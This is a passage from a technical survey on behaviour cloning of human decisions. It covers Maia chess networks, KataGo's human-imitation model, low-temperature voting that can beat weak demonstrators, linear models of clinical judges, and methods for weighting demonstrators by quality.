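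Maia-2 averaged 53.25 percent accuracy on test games from players in three skill groups, compared with 51.39 percent for the best single Maia network. This comparison overstates the gain from merging the networks, because Maia was designed to use a different network for each skill level. Using the best Maia network for each group, among those Tang and colleagues list, would give an average of about 52.4 percent and reduce the gain to about 0.8 points. Some of that gain comes from Maia-2's larger data set, since a version trained on Maia's original data averaged 52.74 percent.

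The improvement in consistency is much larger. In 27 percent of test positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rises with every step up in rating, compared with only 1 percent for Maia's networks. Changing the rating of the player to move alters Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating alters it in up to 6 percent.

Maia-2 also tends to assign a higher probability than Maia's 1900 network to the moves people actually played, and its advantage is greater for blunders than for the best moves. Part of this advantage may come from comparing it with the 1900 network, which was not trained on games by the weaker players who blunder most.

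### Maia-3 and the moves that remain unpredicted

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026, *Chessformer*) trained Maia-3, the most accurate of these models, on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025. They resampled the games so that all skill levels had roughly equal weight. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts its attention to the geometry of chess, in which a bishop's diagonal can closely connect two opposite corners.

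Maia-3 does not use rating categories. It learns one list of numbers, $e_{\text{weak}}$, for a rating of 0 and another, $e_{\text{strong}}$, for a rating of 5000, and represents a rating $k$ by a point on the line between them:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\, e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}}.$$

A rating of 1500 is therefore 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong. The formula also accepts ratings higher than any player's in the data.

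Monroe and colleagues compared several models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games played in 2022. The models included Allie, a chess model that reads a game's record much as a language model reads text, and GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
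| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-3's 5-point lead over Maia-2 comes only partly from its new design. Maia-2 was trained on slower games than those in this test, and its input is only the current position, while Maia-3's input also includes the previous seven. In a small version of Maia-3, adding those earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent.

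Maia-3 still fails to predict 43 percent of moves. Monroe and colleagues attribute part of this error to inconsistency in the players, which no model can remove, and the rest to patterns that a better model could still learn. They think inconsistency dominates among weak and intermediate players, where accuracy levels off at around 50 percent and a larger network helps little. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for a move are harder to learn. Among them, a larger network helps several times as much, and Maia-3 beats the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points.

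The 50 percent ceiling is a conjecture that Monroe and colleagues base on the small gains from larger networks. Measuring it directly would require many players to face the same positions repeatedly. Some of the apparent randomness may also be differences between players with the same rating. Earlier positions improve predictions most for weak players, and Monroe and colleagues suggest that these positions reveal something about who is playing. They also cite earlier work that improved predictions of individual players by training further on those players' games. The best possible accuracy is therefore probably higher for a particular player rated 1200 than for an unknown player with that rating.

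### KataGo's Human SL network

Go has a similar model, the Human SL (supervised learning) network for KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo's developers trained the network on human games and released it in July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, it predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods, and it can also imitate play in handicap games.

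Amateur Go ranks go down from about 20 kyu to 1 kyu as players improve, then up from 1 dan to 9 dan. The user can set the network to any of these ranks, and to play as people did either before or after AlphaZero changed how they open the game. For professionals, the user chooses a year between 1800 and 2023. The network is conditioned on style as well as skill, since a 5-dan player today opens differently from a 5-dan player of 2010.

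Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players’ Moves*, tested the network on amateur games from the Fox Go server, using 1,000 at each rank. As with Maia, accuracy was highest when the requested rank was close to the players' real rank. When the two ranks matched, accuracy ranged from 40.0 percent at 16 kyu to 56.3 percent at 9 dan.

The geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves actually played was 0.098 at 16 kyu and 0.247 at 9 dan. The network was therefore about as uncertain as if there were ten equally likely moves at 16 kyu and four at 9 dan.

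The network differs from people in where it plays. People often answer close to their opponent's last move, and weaker players do so more. Hsueh and Ikeda measured this by adding the horizontal distance, the vertical distance and the larger of the two. At most ranks, the network's moves were much farther away than the human ones. The researchers then increased the probability of nearby moves by an amount chosen for each rank, which made the predictions more accurate:

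| Rank | Average distance, people | Average distance, network | Accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 6.6 | 11.6 | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| 7 kyu | 6.8 | 10.7 | 46.6% | 51.8% |
| 1 kyu | 7.2 | 10.7 | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| 9 dan | 8.8 | 10.4 | 56.3% | 57.8% |

In one game between 1-kyu players, White answered a move by playing right next to it. The network had given that reply a probability of 0.077, and had given 0.720 to a move elsewhere that pushed through the opponent's stones for a very large local gain. After the correction, White's reply became the most likely move, at 0.413. Hsueh and Ikeda say the network does not use the preceding positions as input, which would explain the fault, since a model cannot learn to answer the last move if its input doesn't show which move that was.

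A network that predicts a player's moves well also may not play at that player's strength. Hsueh and Ikeda had the network play 200 games against each of three Go programs of known rank, setting it to the opponent's rank each time. When the network always played its most likely move, it won between 82.5 and 97.5 percent of the games. When it sampled moves with the probabilities it had learned, it won 24.5 to 38.5 percent. Sampling at temperatures between about 0.8 and 0.95, combined with the distance correction, gave results close to even. Choosing the most likely move also makes Maia play above its target rating, as the next section explains.

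These opponents were programs, and a rank earned against people may not predict results against programs. Still, the gap between the two ways of choosing moves is far too wide for that mismatch to explain. The requested rank determines the learned move probabilities, but playing strength also depends on how the program uses them to choose a move.

### What a lower rating changes inside the network

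In Maia-2 and Maia-3, a user can change the requested rating without changing the position or the network's weights. At a low rating, the network may blunder in a position where it would find the best move at a high one. Two studies from 2026 examined what changes inside the network, and they offer evidence on whether it still represents the better move when it plays the worse one.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. It has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are small units that pass information between squares. He removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a given move changed, repeating this at every 100 points from a rating of 700 to 2500. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes caused by heads in layer $\ell$, then

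$$\text{center} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

gives the average depth at which the heads affect that move.

He looked mainly at forks, moves in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the center moved deeper at every step, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. For knight forks, more than half of the shift came below a rating of 1100.

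For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at all ratings. Two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much at a rating of 2500 as at 700, and together accounted for 30 percent of the total effect at 2500. One of them seems to detect squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces. A low rating therefore appears to weaken some of the network's more specialized calculations.

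However, the center also moved deeper for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network became less likely to play them, so deeper calculation is not a sign of a better move. Litman's main results come from positions in which the network chose the fork at every rating, so they show how it supports a good move that it already plays at 700, but not whether it still represents a good move that it fails to play. His preliminary runs on a smaller and a larger Maia-3 suggest the same pattern.

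In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether a low rating removes knowledge from Maia-2 or changes how the network uses it. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at the highest, and switches only once in between.

To measure the network's knowledge, they defined 172 facts about a position that a program can check exactly, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict each fact from the network's internal numbers. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and their accuracy hardly changed with the requested rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate when tested at the lowest.

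This result is weaker than it appears. Maia-2 extracts its board features before it uses the ratings, and both attention blocks add to that information rather than replace it, so simple facts about the board should survive. The 172 facts also require no looking ahead. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, accuracy rose with the requested rating. A low rating may therefore preserve the facts but make the model's evaluation of who is winning less accurate.

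The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Jiao and colleagues froze the whole network except its final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each move. They retrained a separate final layer to choose the best move for each of the 71 facts that had enough suitable positions, then tested it on new positions.

| Requested rating | Original network | Retrained final layer | Amplified features |
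|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% | 42.7% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% | 57.3% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.7% |

The percentages give the share of positions in which the network chose the best move. A final layer retrained only on the network's activations at the highest rating still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band. It was never trained on low-rating activations, so it could not have learned a special rule for them. Those activations must have contained the information needed to pick the best move, in a form similar to that at the highest rating.

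But the researchers tested each retrained layer only on positions in which the best move dealt with the fact it had specialized in. A layer trained on positions with a threatened piece on one particular square, for example, can learn to favor moves that rescue that piece. On positions about other facts, the layers did worse on average than the original network in every band except the lowest. The 82.8 percent therefore measures the network's performance when something outside it has already identified what matters in the position. Identifying that is a large part of chess skill, and it may be the part that is missing at low ratings.

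For the last column of the table, the researchers amplified Maia-2's internal features associated with the relevant fact, without retraining the model. This raised the success rate in the lowest band from 14.4 to 42.7 percent, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3 percent. The result makes it more likely that the network already connects those features to good moves but underuses them at low ratings, although here too the researchers chose which fact to amplify.

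There is good evidence that Maia-2 retains the information needed to find the better move when it is set to a low rating, at least in positions where it finds that move at a high rating. The evidence that it computes the better move and then selects another is much weaker. A stricter test would use one retrained layer for all positions, without sorting them by the relevant fact. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move planning for future work, so the result may not hold for mistakes caused by failing to look ahead.

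They conclude that in tests of AI systems, poor performance under one set of instructions can understate what a model can do. They add that their experiments do not show that language models told to act like beginners work the same way.

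## When demonstrators' errors cancel and when they are amplified

One of the Maia networks learned only from Lichess players rated between 1100 and 1199, yet it plays far better than they do. On 17 November 2025, Lichess' *maia1* page listed its rating as between 1543 and 1569 in slower games, and 1409 in games with four to five minutes on its clock. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1550 should score about 91 points from 100 games against a player rated 1150, while a policy that sampled moves exactly as those lower-rated players do would score about 50.

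Maia avoids that average because it always plays its most likely move instead of sampling. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who "tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes". They add that Maia still makes many human-like blunders.

The committee effect may not explain the whole gap. CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, says the training sets left out moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia therefore never learned from these rushed moves, although they count toward people's ratings. Maia's own rating also comes only from games against opponents who chose to play a computer.

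### How the most likely action becomes a vote

Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how strongly a policy favors its most likely actions. In the usual formula, a clone that has learned the mixture policy $\bar\pi$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, this is the mixture itself. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely action. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit.

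The most likely action in the mixture is the one recorded most often in that state. Choosing it amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. Each demonstrator's vote is weighted by how much data they supplied for that state, and split according to how often they take each action there. The action with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

A group of demonstrators can be right even when each member is usually wrong, because their errors can be spread over different moves. Suppose two players each find the best move in a position 45 percent of the time. The first otherwise always makes one mistake, and the second always makes another. In their pooled records, the best move appears 45 percent of the time and each mistake 27.5 percent, so a clone sampled at low temperature almost always plays the best move.

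Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature helps in two idealized cases. In one, a single demonstrator usually knows the best action but sometimes picks at random among all available actions. Even if this person picks at random 90 percent of the time among 30 chess moves, the best move has a probability of 13 percent and every other move has 3 percent, so the clone's most likely move is always the best one. This works with only one demonstrator because the errors cancel across choices the same person makes at different moments.

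In the other case, each of several demonstrators is perfect in one kind of situation and picks at random in the rest. With ten such demonstrators and 20 available actions, the best action gets 14.5 percent of the vote and every other action gets 4.5 percent, because the specialist always picks the best action while the other nine spread their votes evenly over all 20.

Both proofs assume that someone who doesn't know the answer picks uniformly at random. For a more general condition, let $p$ be the right action's share of the records, and let $q$ be the fraction of all errors that fall on the most popular wrong action. The vote finds the right action when $p > q(1-p)$, or

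$$p > \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

How often demonstrators make the same error matters more than how often they err. If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong actions, the right action needs only about 9 percent of the vote to win. If half the errors fall on one wrong action, the right action needs more than a third of the vote, and if all of them do, it needs more than half.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues use the word *transcendence* for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of its demonstrators. To test whether low-temperature sampling can produce it, they trained several chess models, named ChessFormer, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model has 50 million parameters and takes a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The input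 doesn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

To rate the models, the researchers first had three levels of Stockfish play several hundred games against Maia networks on Lichess, which gave the levels ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The researchers varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere in the paper the 1000 model's rating is nearer 1450. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data.

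These ratings compare ChessFormer with human players through two sets of games between programs, so they may be off by more than the reported margins. But poor calibration alone would not easily explain a gap of 450 points or more between the first model and the best players in its data.

Most of the improvement seems to come from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, at a temperature of 0.001, against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move the model made, they sampled 100 moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0.75.

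| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's first choice | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues interpret the skewed distribution as large gains in a few positions rather than small gains in many. This fits the fact that weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder loses the game. If different players blunder in different positions, the vote removes most of those blunders. The model still isn't a strong player, since about 70 percent of its moves differ from Stockfish's top-ranked move.

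The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. Voting cancels out random errors, but not errors caused by a gap in knowledge that all the players share.

To test this, they measured the entropy of the players' moves, which is higher when players spread their choices over more moves. They divided the entropy by its maximum for the number of legal moves, then averaged the result over positions for which they had more than 100 recorded moves. As they expected, the average fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

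This measure has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Like the blunder predictions described earlier, it mostly leaves out the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur and many decisive blunders may happen. Entropy also does not distinguish errors from differences of style. It is high in a position where strong players choose among five good openings, even though a vote would have no errors to correct.

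A limit on the model could produce the same pattern. A fairly small network that reads only the written moves may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever its data. Because all three models have the same design, we can't use their results to distinguish this explanation from the one based on diversity. Training a larger network on players rated up to 1500 would help test this.

ChessFormer also only approximates the vote in the theory, because it generates each move one character at a time. Low temperature still favors popular moves, but it can miss the most popular one. Suppose three knight moves have a probability of 20 percent each and a pawn move has 40 percent. The pawn move is the most popular, but the knight moves total 60 percent, so the most likely first character is "N", for knight. A model that always picks the most likely character will then play a knight move.

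Zhang and colleagues found similar effects outside chess. In a small simulation, five experts sorted points into ten classes, each using the correct rule with his own random distortions. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Several language models also answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately at lower temperatures. But the researchers had no measure of the skill of the people who wrote the models' training text, so this second result doesn't show that the models outperformed those people.

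They also caution that removing errors is not the same as finding solutions that no human expert could devise. If actions are discrete and the model fits the demonstrations perfectly, a vote can only select an action that at least one demonstrator sometimes takes.

### Three routes past the best demonstrator

Abreu and colleagues call the vote *skill denoising* and describe two other ways in which a clone can outperform all its demonstrators.

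Denoising requires that the demonstrators cover the same situations and make uncorrelated errors. In the simulation with invented facts, the errors were uncorrelated by design because the experts' false beliefs were random. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

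Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real nonexperts often share misconceptions. To get around this, they propose *skill selection*, in which people supply more of the data on subjects they know well, as in the earlier case of the lawyer and the cryptographer. Suppose 10 percent of people are lawyers who know the answer to a legal question, and everyone else believes the same wrong answer. If everyone writes about the question equally often, the wrong answer wins the vote by 90 to 10. The right answer wins only if the lawyers write more than half of the training data on the question.

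The simulation had a setting, $\alpha$, for how closely experts kept to their own subjects. An expert who knew a fraction $s$ of a cluster of facts wrote down each relevant belief with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knew a tenth of a cluster wrote down a tenth of the beliefs he held about it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, he wrote down 28 percent, most of them false. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, but the experts' false beliefs were again random, so this experiment did not test whether specialists can outvote a misconception that everyone else shares.

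In *skill generalization*, the model combines what several demonstrators know to answer questions that none of them can answer. For example, if one demonstrator knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town, the model can say who governs the person's birthplace, though neither demonstrator can.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a billion-parameter language model, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included up to 80,000 combined facts in which both parts came from the same expert's subject, so the model could learn the form of the question. The model then correctly answered 34 percent of new questions that combined two experts' subjects. Simple guessing rules based on which names appeared together scored 20 percent. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37 percent.

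When the model could write out the intermediate step, the score rose above 60 percent. The researchers point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, because the model can then answer each half of the question from a source that covers it. The experts wrote no false statements, so the experiment shows that a clone can combine correct knowledge, but does not show that combining it corrects errors.

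### Statistical models of human judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found a related effect in the judgments of clinical psychologists. He used ratings from 29 psychologists who had judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based only on the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that person's ratings as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the patients' real diagnoses, so this was behavior cloning with a linear policy.

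He then measured how well the psychologists and their models predicted the real diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. The difference was small, but 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When he fitted the models to one seventh of the patients and tested them on the others, 79 percent still were.

These models do not take a vote. They improve on the psychologist by being consistent. A person who sees the same scores twice may give different ratings because of fatigue or distraction, but a fixed formula gives the same rating each time. The formula also loses any valid judgment that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg writes the model's advantage in correlation as

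$$\Delta = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how well another predicts the diagnoses. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and the diagnoses that the formulas don't explain. For the typical psychologist, the gain from removing inconsistency was about 0.07 and the loss of valid judgment was about 0.05.

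Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings for each patient. This average had a correlation of 0.35, higher than the typical model's, but a linear model of the average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the individual variation, so the gain from modeling fell to about 0.04, while the loss stayed at about 0.05.

The models usually beat the person they copied, but the typical model did not beat the best psychologist in the group. That psychologist had a correlation of 0.39, higher than the correlation for the average of all 29 ratings. So none of this is transcendence in the sense Zhang and colleagues use.

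Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared results from five studies, including Goldberg's. He also tested two kinds of linear models that did not use the judges' ratings, one with weights of random size and one with equal weights. In both, the researchers chose only whether a higher value of each variable should count for or against the outcome. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

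| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

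The models of judges beat the judges in all five studies. But random weights did about as well as those models on average, and equal weights always did better. This weakens the idea that a model works by extracting a sound method that the expert applies inconsistently. Almost any consistent formula would have worked once someone had chosen relevant variables and knew whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thinks human experts are very good at choosing and coding the variables but poor at combining them.

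He knew of one published exception, a 1976 study in which 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 percent of the time and their models 72 percent. Goldberg later adjusted the financial ratios for their uneven distributions and found that most of the models then beat the officers.

Such comparisons are straightforward only when researchers know the right answer for every case. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where records show crimes only for the defendants whom judges released.

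### When the vote picks the blunder

A statistical model can also reproduce its judges' mistakes. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will give it the wrong weight too. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* makes the same distinction more generally. Algorithms can remove *noise*, or unwanted variation between judgments of the same problem, but they can also make consistent errors, often because of flaws in their training data.

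A vote can make such errors more frequent than they are in the data. In the earlier chess example, the mixture policy gives the best move 35 percent and the tempting blunder 38 percent. If the other 27 percent is split equally among three moves, lowering the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | Best move | Tempting blunder | Other moves | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 0.36 |
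| 0.5 | 42% | 50% | 8% | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% | Almost 0% | 0.25 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |

At a temperature near 0, the clone blunders every time. Its expected score is 0.10, compared with 0.51 for the strong players and 0.29 for the weak players, half of whom avoid the blunder. An opponent who discovers this can exploit it in every game that reaches the position.

At a temperature of 0.5, the clone plays the best move 42 percent of the time, up from 35 percent, because the less popular individual mistakes lose probability first. A test that counted only correct moves would record an improvement, even though the shared mistake has also become more likely and lowered the expected score.

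The condition derived earlier explains why the best move loses. The blunder accounts for 58 percent of all errors in this position, so the best move needs about 37 percent of the vote to win, but it has only 35 percent. The calculation applies whether or not the demonstrators are weak, and a later section considers errors that even the best ones share.

Collecting more data from the same players makes the result worse. In a sample of 100 moves, the best move would come out ahead of the blunder by luck about a third of the time. In a sample of 10,000, that would almost never happen. A larger sample makes the action that demonstrators choose most often more likely to win the vote, whether that action is right or a shared error.

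Maia provides evidence that real games contain errors of both kinds. CSSLab reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25 percent of the time. Because Maia plays the move it predicts, it would make the same blunder every time it reached one of those positions. In the other cases, it predicted a different move, so the vote removed that mistake, although the replacement was not necessarily good.

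Maia's high rating shows that, over whole games, the errors it avoids matter more than the ones it repeats. But a rating averages over all positions, so it can rise even if the network always errs in some of them.

A small difference in who supplied the data can determine whether an error survives. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia networks predict up to a rating of about 1500. Real players presumably give up such a move gradually as they improve, but networks that always play their first choice switch abruptly from always playing it to never playing it. In the earlier chess example, the switch comes when weak players supply two thirds of the moves. If they supplied 65 percent instead of 70, the best move would lead the blunder by 37.5 to 36 percent, and at low temperature the clone would play the best move every time.

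## Selecting and weighting demonstrators

Engineers can change each demonstrator's share of the data by dropping some records or counting others more heavily, if they can tell good records from bad ones. To do this, some methods need quality labels or a small set of trusted records. Others need only the name of the person who produced each record, or the results of running the trained policy.

### How weights change the mixture

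Weighted cloning maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v_k \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k),$$

where $v_k$ is the weight of record $k$. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

In the earlier chess example, the pooled records contain the best move 35 percent of the time, the tempting blunder 38 percent and other moves 27 percent. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.60 that a strong player made the best move, 0.08 for the blunder and 0.22 for the others. Multiplying the shares by these weights gives 21, 3 and 6 percent. Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, these become 70, 10 and 20 percent, which matches how often the strong players make each move.

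This works in general. If demonstrator $E$ supplies a fraction $w_E(s)$ of the records in state $s$, the probability that a recorded action came from $E$ is

$$v(s,a) = \frac{w_E(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Multiplying the mixture $\bar\pi$ by this weight cancels the denominator and leaves only $\pi_E$. The clone still blunders 10 percent of the time, because the strong players do. The weights sum to only 30 percent of the number of original records, so weighting adds no evidence about the strong players beyond their own records.

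### Filtering with a trusted set

When someone has labeled the demonstrators by skill, an engineer can drop the weak ones. Most large collections have no such labels, but a person can often pick out a few good records. Wang and colleagues designed positive-unlabeled behavioral cloning (PUBC) for this situation. It starts with a trusted set from one expert, typically 0.1 to 0.4 percent the size of the whole collection, and treats everything else as unlabeled.

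A classifier also needs negative examples. PUBC creates them by pairing a state from one record with an action from another, or with a random action. The network then learns to output the probability $F(s,a)$ that a pair came from the expert. Because one policy usually controls a whole episode, PUBC averages this probability over the episode's $T$ steps and accepts the episode if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F(s_t, a_t) \ge c.$$

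The threshold $c$ lies at a dip in the distribution of episode scores. Several classifiers, each trained on a different sample, vote on every episode. The accepted episodes replace the trusted set, and the process repeats until the set changes by no more than 2 percent. Plain behavior cloning on the final set produces the policy.

The researchers tested PUBC on simulated walking bodies and on a three-fingered robot, both real and simulated, that pushes or lifts a cube. All the demonstrators were computer policies, so the researchers knew the source of each episode. PUBC classified 99.6 percent of episodes correctly on average, compared with 88 and 90 percent for two standard methods of the same type. The table, in which higher scores are better, includes discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC), which trains a classifier and a policy together and uses the classifier to favor data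 that resembles the expert's.

| Task | Average demonstration | Plain cloning | DWBC | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, real robot | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pushing, real robot | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Average of 12 data sets | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The classifier measures resemblance to one expert rather than quality. On data from two equally good simulated experts controlling a humanoid body, PUBC discarded one expert's records and still raised the score from 0.69 to 0.85, probably because the remaining data were more consistent. PUBC would also tend to discard data from a better demonstrator with a different style. For the three-fingered robot, the trusted set consisted of the episodes with the highest returns, so those tests did rely on rewards.

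Unlike a computer policy, which behaves the same way throughout an episode, a person may fumble the grasp of a nut and then place it perfectly. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) therefore judge parts of a demonstration separately in *Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations in Robotic Manipulation*. Their method, Select Segments to Imitate (S2I), cuts each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes or the arm nearly stops.

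S2I needs three expert demonstrations for reference. It expands each one into 500 good and 500 bad examples, making the bad ones by adding noise to the path or pairing it with the wrong final image. A network learns a representation in which good segments lie close together. S2I then compares each new segment with its 64 nearest labeled examples, weights closer examples more heavily, and accepts the segment if good examples make up at least half of the total weight.

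The software repairs the rejected segments instead of deleting them. Starting at a segment's first point, it considers the later points whose direction is within 75 degrees of the direction to the segment's end, moves to the nearest one, and repeats until it reaches the end. This produces a path with fewer detours. The states on the detours stay in the training set, but each gets a new command that leads back to the shorter path.

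Chen and colleagues tested the parts of S2I on robomimic recordings of real operators, using the cloning method with memory. The table gives the relative change in success rate, averaged over six experiments:

| Treatment of the data | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Repair every segment | −27.5% |
| Keep only good demonstrations | +0.8% |
| Keep only good segments | +1.8% |
| Keep good demonstrations and repair the rest | +14.2% |
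| Keep good segments and repair the rest | +17.1% |

Selection alone hardly helped, and repair without selection did serious damage, which the researchers attribute to changes in segments that were already good. The classifier therefore seems to have been useful mainly for deciding which recordings to leave unchanged.

### Estimating expertise from identities

Some datasets have no quality labels but do record who gave each demonstration. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) presents ILEED, a method that uses only these identities in addition to the demonstrations. It learns a policy and estimates each demonstrator's expertise at the same time.

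ILEED describes each state by a list of numbers $f(s)$, which represent how much various skills matter there, and each demonstrator $i$ by a list $\omega_i$, which represents how good that person is at each skill. The expertise level is

$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An operator can therefore have high expertise at grasping and low expertise at placing.

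The next step is to predict what each demonstrator does. When the actions are discrete, ILEED models a demonstrator as a blend of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and a random choice among the available actions $A$:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

For robot commands, the optimal policy is a mixture of bell curves, and lower expertise makes every curve wider.

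Because $\pi^*$ is unknown, a network $\pi$ takes its place. Training adjusts $\pi$, the state descriptions and the demonstrator descriptions together to maximize the log-probability of all demonstrators' recorded actions. If every expertise level were 1, this would be ordinary behavior cloning. After training, $\pi$ can be used without the expertise estimates.

The derivative of this objective shows which records affect the policy most. A recorded action $a$ from demonstrator $i$ changes $\pi$ as it would in ordinary cloning, multiplied by

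$$\frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\rho_i(s))/|A|}.$$

An action's weight is the model's estimated probability that the action came from the optimal policy rather than from the random choice. The weight is higher when the player's estimated expertise is higher and when the current policy, learned from everyone's records, gives the action a higher probability. Suppose there are ten legal moves and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 0.5. A record of that move gets a weight of 0.95 if the player's expertise is 0.8, and 0.56 if it is 0.2. For a move with a probability of 0.01, the weights are 0.29 and 0.02.

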